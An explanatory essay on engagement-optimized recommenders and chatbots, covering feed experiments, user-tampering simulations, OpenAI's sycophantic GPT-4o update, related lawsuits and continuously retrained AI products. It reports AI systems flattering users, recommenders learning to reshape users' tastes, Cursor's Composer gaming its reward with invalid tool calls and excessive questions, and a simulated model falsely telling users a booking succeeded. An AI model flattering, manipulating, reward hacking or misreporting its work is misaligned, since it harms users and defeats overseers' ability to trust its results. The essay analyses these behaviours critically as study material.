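*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) tested whether users of an Indian video platform were better off without engagement ranking. The platform, which the paper calls TipTop, is similar to TikTok. Two million users received randomly chosen posts instead of a personalized feed, and six million kept the normal algorithm, which optimized time spent. The study focused on "toxic" posts, mainly abusive political posts about India's Muslim minority.

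Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts over a month and spent 35% less time on the platform. Personalization had been showing more toxic posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to people who didn't, so removing it had opposite effects on the two groups. Among people who had previously seen the most toxic content, the control group saw 38 toxic posts a month and the random group saw about half as many. Among those who had previously seen the least, the control group saw 10 and the random group saw 13.

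The drop in use suggests that most people valued the personalized feed. It is weaker evidence that the feed was good for them, because a random feed is a very poor alternative. People would also spend less time in a library that shelved its books at random, but that wouldn't prove the old arrangement was the best.

Chronological feeds are a more realistic alternative, but they also have drawbacks. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. People with chronological feeds spent less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Cunningham and colleagues report that time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% and 20%. If Facebook users saw a fifth fewer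 posts, they would still have seen about 36% more untrustworthy posts (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36).

The normal feeds in these experiments combined engagement ranking with quality scores, which the companies had added to demote bad content. A chronological feed removes both, so the comparison doesn't show that engagement ranking itself filters out untrustworthy posts. To learn what engagement ranking does alone, a company would have to keep it and remove only the quality scores, as Facebook did in the holdout experiment described earlier.

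All these experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. In the model, retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average, but they rose in about a third of the months. The model lets users see only accounts they have already retweeted, so it leaves out the new accounts an algorithm might introduce.

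### When engagement and quality conflict

Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with people from seven large platforms, many of whom reported that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality. They thought this conflict between engagement and quality was stronger for political and health content, which fits the Twitter audit.

Facebook asked its users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". According to an internal analysis from 2020, posts with very wide reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, got fewer "good" answers and more "bad" ones than average.

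In 2021 Facebook changed how it ranked civic posts, meaning those about politics and social issues. Ranking formulas are typically weighted sums of predicted reactions,

$$\text{score}=w_{\text{like}}\,p_{\text{like}}+w_{\text{comment}}\,p_{\text{comment}}+w_{\text{share}}\,p_{\text{share}}+\dots,$$

where each $p$ is the predicted probability of a reaction and each $w$ is a weight that the company sets. For civic posts, Facebook set the weights on comments and shares to zero. Suppose the weights had been 1 for a like and 10 each for a comment and a share. A careful article with probabilities of 6%, 1% and 1% would score 0.26, and an angry post with 3%, 4% and 2% would score 0.63. Without the weights on comments and shares, the article scores 0.06 and the angry post 0.03, so the article comes first. Two other platforms at the workshop said that they also used modified rankings for civic and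 health posts.

Outsiders can easily misjudge how strongly quality and engagement conflict, because they see only the posts a ranking has let through. Suppose four kinds of post are equally common: engaging and good, engaging and bad, dull and good, dull and bad. Quality and engagement are then unrelated. If the feed drops only the posts that are both dull and bad, all of the dull posts left in the feed are good, compared with half of the engaging ones. An analyst who saw only the feed would find a negative relationship between quality and engagement that the ranking had created. Cunningham and colleagues warn of this problem, but say participants felt they had enough evidence to infer a real conflict.

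The survey question is also open to doubt. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey can't independently confirm those measures, and it is weak evidence of whether a post was good for the person who read it.

### Does coming back mean that users benefit?

Jonathan Stray, who led the six-month experiment, makes the best case for engagement ranking in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024). He argues that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. Ranking by engagement does make people return. Several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and these users came back less often and spent less time there.

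In *Retentive Relevance*, a study at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users one of three questions after a video: whether it was worth their time, whether it matched their interests, or how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Without any survey answers, the researchers' model correctly predicted whether a user would come back the next day 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding the answer about whether the video was worth the user's time left it at 78%.

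So whether people come back tomorrow is at least partly separate from whether they think today's video was worth watching. The result concerns one video and one day, and the model already had a lot of data on each user's behaviour. Over years, people may well leave a platform that wastes their time.

Meta then ranked videos higher if it predicted that users would want to return for more like them, and lower if it predicted they wouldn't. In a 14-day A/B test, reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%, a tiny but statistically significant gain in retention. The change seems to have served both the company and its users, though Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week test can't establish longer-run value to users.

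According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically shift broader measures of users' lives, such as well-being and polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction" and found that general well-being was no different in a group that had gone six months without the change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that greatly reduced how much people saw from sources on their own political side but didn't change polarization.

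These results make it unlikely that a typical change to a feed has a large effect on its average user, but they don't rule out serious harm to a few users. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone changed by 0.05, or that 5% of users changed by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. Small average effects are also hard to detect. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05.

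Experiments on individual users also miss changes in what people publish. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, recalls publishers saying that Facebook's incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. Users with chronological feeds see such posts too, so comparing them with users whose feeds are ranked can't measure the damage.

### Raising the score by changing the users

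A recommender can also change its users' tastes, which so far have served as a fixed standard for judging the feed. Suppose it predicts which article each reader will click on. It is right 90% of the time for the half of its readers who have narrow interests and 50% of the time for the other half, who have broad interests, so its overall accuracy is 70%.

Now suppose half of the readers with broad interests get bored and leave. Two thirds of the remaining readers are easy to predict, so accuracy rises to about 77%, although the system has learned nothing. If the readers with broad interests all stay instead, but their interests narrow until the system predicts 70% of their clicks, accuracy rises to 80%. In both cases accuracy rises because the readers are different.

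*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system meant to maximize only its present reward will start to give up some of that reward to change its future conditions. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives that the system itself causes. It isn't always bad, since a working collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing crashes.

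They used a simple game in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's reward by 1. Here it represents the unwanted behaviour of giving up reward now to change later conditions. An algorithm that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, and ordinary learning algorithms almost always did.

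The researchers then added a second layer of learning called population-based training. It works like this:

1. Many copies of the algorithm play separate games at the same time, each learning only from its current reward.
2. At regular intervals, the training process compares their scores.
3. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then slightly changes each copy's learning settings.

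With large populations, the algorithms often learned to cooperate. The rewards hadn't changed, and each copy still learned only from its current reward. But copies that happened to cooperate had better conditions in later rounds and higher scores, so the process kept copying them. Shorter intervals gave it more opportunities to copy them.

A company's launch process could have a similar effect. If the company runs several recommenders for a month, each with its own users, and keeps the one with the highest engagement, it may select one that made its users easier to engage. This can happen even if nobody rewarded the recommenders for changing their users and none of them plans ahead.

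Another experiment needed no second layer. The researchers used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. Since its input also didn't include its previous choice, it was in effect a simple two-armed bandit. It picked the action with the higher estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

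This happens because the algorithm tends to repeat its actions. When it mostly cooperates, its reward is usually 0. If it switches to defecting, it gets 1/2 the first time but −1/2 after that, so its estimate for defecting soon falls below its estimate for cooperating and it switches back. It does this without planning ahead, by crediting each action with the effects of conditions that its own earlier choices created, much as Thompson sampling in the shop example credited version A with the good sales of the first day.

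### From simulated readers to real ones

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Each simulated reader belonged to a type with its own interests. Whenever the system showed a reader an article at the top, readers of that type became more interested in its topic. Readers became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they didn't. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran it 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without.

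With the extra layer, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Readers changed in both versions because the researchers had built that into the simulation. The experiment shows that the way a system is trained can increase this change even when its objective stays the same. When the two versions were equally accurate, the extra layer caused more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak recommenders can't exploit the opportunity to change readers.

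The researchers tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the algorithms among the separate environments. If an algorithm gives up immediate results with one group of readers to get better ones later, the next algorithm gets the benefit. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news recommender. A bandit that reassigns users at every visit does something similar, since an arm that makes users easier to please improves the results of whichever arm serves them next, but the failure in the news simulation is a reason not to rely on reassignment as a remedy.

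Other researchers have studied recommenders that plan ahead. In 2021 Evans and Kasirzadeh described "user tampering", in which a recommender changes people's opinions to raise long-run engagement. In their simulation of political content, a Q-learning algorithm learned to polarize users with its early recommendations because polarized users responded more reliably to later ones. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating such shifts before a recommender is launched. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under the new recommender, and penalized changes that went too far beyond what would happen without its influence. With simulated users, this avoided manipulative strategies and still produced engagement.

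Real users may be harder to change. After Kalra's users had seen random posts for a month, a survey precise enough to detect a difference of five percentage points found no difference between their political attitudes and those of the control group. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%, and concludes that behaviour depends mainly on tastes that people already have. However, a month is short, and the experiment tested whether removing the algorithm undoes its influence, not whether the algorithm had influenced people in the first place.

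The X experiment suggests that the difference matters. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of them ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If they had gone back to their chronological feeds, they would have seen 60% more posts from such accounts. People who switched the algorithm off mostly kept the accounts they already followed. This may explain why experiments that turn an algorithm off find such small effects, and it means that the chronological feed in the Twitter audit already reflected some of the algorithm's influence.

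Some people may have found accounts they would always have liked, so following new accounts doesn't prove that their tastes changed. The two groups also differed before the experiment, because one had chosen the chronological feed. But the algorithm changed what these users would see in future.

There is also evidence that personalized ranking keeps some users active. On the Indian platform, users who had seen the most toxic content viewed 23% fewer posts once their feeds became random, and they reported spending more time on other apps.

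These field experiments show that recommenders can change people's behaviour and the mix of active users. So far, only simulations have shown a recommender learning to cause such changes because they raised its reward. A platform could test for this in a live system by randomly assigning users to two recommenders that differ only in the length of time over which they maximize reward, and then showing both groups the same feed. If users of the recommender with the longer time horizon had become easier to engage, they would still engage more than the other group after the switch.

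## Why did user tests favour the sycophantic version of GPT-4o?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people. The update had done well in tests on real users. Like a feed that ranks posts by engagement, it gave people more of what they reacted well to. A developer can train a chatbot to write whatever users reward, rather than only choosing among existing posts as a feed does.

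Researchers call this fault sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Two detailed accounts explain how it reached users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own post-mortem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who worked with colleagues at the newspaper to interview more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

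### From many candidates to one release

OpenAI's engineers created many versions of the update, each trained slightly differently. The company chose a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Neither account gives the size of these gains or the number of users in the tests.

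HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the newspaper that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

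OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says that some testers felt the model was slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but that the hands-on tests did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts therefore differ on whether the company overruled a specific warning or failed to understand a vague one. In each, OpenAI launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious faults, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According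 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The complaints don't necessarily contradict the A/B tests. They came from the most vocal users, and average approval can rise even if a minority strongly objects. People may also have noticed a pattern when they shared examples online, where each of them alone would have taken the chatbot's reply for a compliment. OpenAI didn't report in its post-mortem whether average ratings fell after the launch.

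### One signal, two uses

Users' ratings influenced the update twice, first in training and then in the decision to launch.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

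A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose answers differ only in usefulness $u$ and flattery $f$. The original reward is $u-f$, and thumbs-up ratings follow $u+2f$. If the developer adds the ratings with weight $w$, training maximizes

$$(u-f)+w(u+2f)=(1+w)\,u+(2w-1)\,f.$$

Flattery lowers the total reward when $w$ is below 1/2, but above 1/2 training encourages it, even though the original penalty is still in place.

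Now suppose $w=1$ and the new version gains 1 point in usefulness and 2 in flattery. By the original standard it is 1 point worse, but its ratings are 5 points better. If the developer runs an A/B test and counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the new version wins easily. The test is accurate, since users do rate the new version higher, but it measures the same quantity that training has just raised. It shows whether the training worked, not whether ratings were a good thing to train on. A larger test would only make the developer more confident that users rate the new version higher.

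Choosing among several versions can make this worse. Even if training had ignored the ratings, a company that picked the highest-rated of several otherwise equal versions would tend to pick the most flattering one.

OpenAI's A/B tests also included side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. The usage data could have exposed the problem if flattery had put people off returning, but the employees said that HH's users returned more. If flattery raises ratings, preferences and return visits, favourable results on all three provide much less reassurance than they would if the measures were independent.

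OpenAI's automated evaluations did not depend on users' approval and generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022. At OpenAI, only the staff who talked to the model could notice the problem, and the company gave their opinion less weight than the metrics.

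The contribution of the ratings reward is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to memory and to the use of fresher data may also have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams had a simpler diagnosis, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed unintended effects of the system message at launch. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the ratings reward and compare the results, and neither account describes such a test.

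### What a bandit would have changed

In both accounts, people decided to launch after an ordinary A/B test, even though they knew of an objection. Having a human make the decision was therefore not enough to protect users.

Suppose a bandit had compared HH with the existing version, using next-day return as its reward, and had given each version to 100,000 users on the first day. If 50.5% of HH's users came back and 50% of the existing version's users did, HH's lead would be about 2.2 standard errors. Thompson sampling would then have given HH to about 99% of the next day's users. Model Behavior's objection would have had no effect unless somebody stopped the algorithm.

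A bandit would also have made the reversal harder. OpenAI's staff looked at complaints and internal signals over the weekend and decided to withdraw a version that had won its tests. A bandit would have moved people away from HH only if HH's return rate had fallen below the older version's. If people had quickly tired of the flattery, this might have happened without a staff decision, which is an advantage of automatic allocation. But if they had kept coming back, the bandit would have kept serving them HH.

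A bandit could not have produced HH, because the flattery came from how OpenAI built and instructed the model. So replacing bandits with A/B tests does not solve the problem when a developer also trains on users' reactions.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG, and described its behaviour as more balanced. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

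The two descriptions are compatible if GG was more balanced than HH but still too flattering. Comparing a model with the previous version can show which is better, but not whether the better one is good enough. Suppose a company scores flattery from 0 to 100 and blocks any update that adds more than 3 points. Five updates that add 2 points each will all pass, although together they add 10. If users object and the company withdraws the fifth, the restored model is still 8 points more flattering than the original. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it hasn't reported how much each one changed the model's sycophancy.

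GPT-4o already sided with users too readily before GG. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used the November 2024 version in an experiment on advice. The experiment included four disputes picked from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong and GPT-4o had disagreed. Four selected cases can't show how common the fault was, but they show that the March version would have been a poor standard of neutrality even if it had behaved exactly like the November one.

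Gradual changes are hard to explain afterwards. In Anthropic's data, for example, Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment potential became more common in user-rated conversations with Claude between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new models but built up over several months. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, different users had started to give feedback, or existing users had become more open about their problems.

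### Do people really prefer flattering answers?

OpenAI's A/B results are not public, but controlled experiments support the idea that flattery makes users rate responses more highly and want to return. In *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by forum users to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

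They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of the four disputes and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI model that had been set up either to take the participant's side or to challenge the participant. The table gives the effect of the approving answers, in points on a seven-point scale.

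| | First imagined-dispute experiment | Second imagined-dispute experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. They were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to real use, but were in the same direction. In their messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

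Participants did not seem to notice the bias. In the 2025 version of the study, they mentioned the AI's objectivity or fairness about as often when it flattered them as when it did not. People who mistake flattery for an honest opinion have no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

One of the experiments also varied the tone. Whether the answer approved of people's behaviour affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, casual style made no significant difference to either. Some testers in OpenAI's vibe check worried mainly about tone, but a company could make its chatbot sound more restrained and still leave it telling people that they had done nothing wrong.

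The study has important limits. It compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues found neutral answers hard to test because readers often took them as approval. In the live chat, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The researchers measured people's intentions after a single conversation, not whether they later came back or made peace with a friend.

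These results fit the earlier finding that potentially disempowering conversations with Claude received above-average ratings. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in every domain they examined, including relationships and health. But they also tested a more carefully designed reward and found that it mostly lacked this bias.

The test used a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and which developers use to reward a model in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test worked as follows:

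1. The researchers generated 360 conversations likely to tempt a model into disempowering answers, such as settling a moral question on the user's behalf.
2. They drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another model labelled the disempowering ones.
3. They chose the answer that the preference model scored highest, from a small sample of the answers or from a larger one. Choosing from a larger sample means optimizing harder for the score.

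Harder optimization barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model therefore did not share the bias of the raw ratings, but it did not protect against such answers either. The conversations were artificial and the labels were noisy, so the result is weak evidence about everyday use. It suggests that the damage depends on how a developer turns feedback into a reward, as OpenAI also concluded. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

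### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later post-mortem promised several changes to the release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even if the A/B tests look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely.
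- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before each release.
- Staff who talk to the model get more say in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first change matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. In April the company had a warning but no rule that let a warning outweigh good metrics. The new rule still depends on managers being willing to use it when a popular version is ready for release.

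OpenAI also promised better A/B tests, but these are poor at detecting rare harms. In a later analysis of conversations, OpenAI found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them may have had such symptoms regardless of what the chatbot did. If a new version raised that share by a tenth, to 0.077%, an A/B test would need about 2.4 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

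### Are return visits a sign of usefulness?

OpenAI still treats return visits as a good sign. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the New York Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches whether users return because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

As with feeds, this argument is partly right, since people who get wrong answers or bad code have good reason to go elsewhere. But it works better for coding than for personal advice. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the answers that made people less willing to apologize also made them about 13% more inclined to return. A company therefore can't tell from return visits whether it is helping users or flattering them.

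Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They report that, on average, the participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. But a company can't assume that it serves its most frequent users best.

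The conflict grew after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The memo shows that managers were still under pressure to raise the kind of metric on which HH had won. It is not evidence that OpenAI made its models more flattering again, because a company can also reach such a goal with better features.

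Some users wanted GPT-4o back after they had tried the alternative. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that OpenAI planned to drop the model when it launched GPT-5, kept it for paying customers after protests, and later set its retirement for February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day. The preference of users who wanted to keep GPT-4o deserves more weight than a quick thumbs-up, because they had used it for months. But strong attachment can come with both benefit and dependence. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, but that some could grieve over its loss as they would over a friend.

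### What the lawsuits allege

Plaintiffs go further than the evidence so far and accuse OpenAI of designing sycophancy to increase use. In November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and the Social Media Victims Law Center announced seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI had engineered GPT-4o to maximize engagement and had released it despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. A later suit over a user's suicide, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), makes a similar claim about the model's design. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep users "hooked" regardless of truth, because more use brings more training data and a higher market value.

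Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The states present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for different age groups and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

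OpenAI has confirmed that it trained on ratings and launched HH because test users liked it. Employees have added that users were also more likely to return daily to HH than to the other versions tested. These facts don't establish that anyone set out to make the model sycophantic, which OpenAI denies, or that the model caused particular deaths. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but we can't tell from these cases what would have happened without the chatbot. HH was also in general use for only a few days, whereas the lawsuits concern ChatGPT's design over a much longer period.

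Internal documents could provide better evidence of intent. In June 2026, as part of a multistate investigation, New York's attorney general demanded records on how OpenAI maintains engagement and encourages continued use, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond constructively. The records might show whether the people who approved updates like HH knew that flattery was bringing users back.

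## What happens when an AI product is updated continuously from live users?

OpenAI usually left weeks or months between its updates to GPT-4o, so staff could try each one and object before its release. Other companies now update AI products every few days or hours, and some let software write the next version. Four of these companies have published results. Each improved its target metric, but none tested whether the new versions left users better off.

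### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor's model Composer writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor announced, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on November 30 that the product's new name is Grok Build. Jackson and colleagues described the training system under the old name. It repeats this cycle:

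1. Cursor's software records how users react to the current version of the model and turns their reactions into rewards. One cycle covers billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
2. The training system works out how to change the model's weights so that it earns more reward, and changes them.
3. Cursor runs automated tests on the new version, including its own benchmark CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
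4. If the results are good, the company releases the new version, whose users then supply the next round of reactions.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. This speed helps because users are then reacting to the same model that Cursor is training. If their reactions were to an older version, Cursor would be more likely to push a habit past the point where it is useful.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, more of the model's edits stayed in users' code (+2.28%), and users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (−3.13%) and waited less for answers (−10.3%). Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. The first two figures reflect the kind of reactions Cursor trains on, so, like the ratings in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, they show that the training worked but not necessarily that the code got better. But programmers have good reason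 to delete bad code, so an edit that stays is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up.

Such short cycles leave no time to test each version for slow effects. A release every five hours would also mean 144 new versions in 30 days, so small losses that pass each check can add up much faster than with GPT-4o's occasional updates.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer twice learned to protect its reward in ways that Cursor hadn't intended, a problem known as reward hacking.

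Cursor's Composer model carries out tasks by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a tool call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing.

Suppose success earns 1, failure costs 1, and Composer would succeed with probability $p$. An honest attempt is worth

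$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

on average, while a broken call is worth 0 because the example disappears. Broken calls therefore pay off whenever $p$ is below one half. Cursor solved the problem by counting them as failures. At −1, a broken call is never better than an attempt.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward but a question could not. Cursor couldn't penalize all questions, since programmers want them when an instruction is unclear. But the reward never discouraged asking another question, and the model edited code less and less often until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

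### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to pull off with real users than in simulated training. In a simulation, a trick just raises the score, but people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each trick they encounter in effect becomes a bug report.

Cursor's own examples only partly support this. Composer learned both tricks while real programmers were giving feedback, so their reactions didn't prevent either one. Cursor caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring.

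The argument works best for failures that users notice and dislike. If the code doesn't run, the programmer removes it or complains, and the reward falls. The argument is much weaker for mistakes that nobody notices in time to affect the reward. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so if someone finds a security hole three months later, the edit has already been rewarded as a success.

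Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this kind of failure with simulated users. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another model that played the user. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. A real traveller might give a thumbs-up before finding out that it had failed.

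Users also don't report faults that they enjoy, as the GPT-4o update showed. In another of the simulations, users who felt tempted by drugs or violence gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them, so the model learned to do so. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this among real users of Meta's social chatbots. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common. A model that had learned to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, because users rarely rate a question. Training on user feedback can therefore lead a model to ask too few questions as well as too many.

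Users may also notice less as AI agents do more of the work. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before returning to the user, and think feedback will then be rarer but clearer because the user can judge a complete result. But a user who sees only the result has fewer chances to catch an agent taking a shortcut. In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) describes verification as the biggest emerging bottleneck now that such agents work in parallel.

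### A mental-health chatbot that optimizes next-day retention

Ash is a chatbot for mental-health support from the company Slingshot AI. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how the company repeatedly rewrote its system prompt, which sets out Ash's conversational strategies and safety rules. Each cycle went as follows:

1. AI agents analysed conversations under the current prompt, looked for recurring faults and wrote new prompts. A run took about an hour and cost $66 on average.
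2. Clinicians reviewed the new prompts before any user encountered them. They could reject a prompt but did not rewrite any. One to three prompts went forward.
3. An A/B test compared these with the current prompt for about 48 hours.
4. Automated checks measured safety violations and sycophancy in the answers. A prompt that did worse than the current one on either could not win.
5. Of the remaining prompts, the one with the largest gain in next-day retention became the new standard, even if the gain was not statistically significant. If none did better, the old prompt stayed.

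The table gives the results of the eight cycles. All gains are relative to the prompt then in use.

| Cycle | Main change in the winning prompt | Measured gain in retention | Probability that it beat the old prompt | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First AI-written prompt | 5.91% | 88% | 1.63% |
| 2 | Slower pace in the first session | 2.45% | 82% | 1.48% |
| 3 | None, old prompt kept | – | – | 0% |
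| 4 | Pacing and a ban on jargon | 1.52% | 63% | 1.10% |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | 5.12% | 98% | 2.56% |
| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | 1.77% | 77% | 1.30% |
| 7 | More variety between turns | 3.09% | 92% | 1.91% |
| 8 | Active identity construction | 6.53% | 98% | 2.53% |

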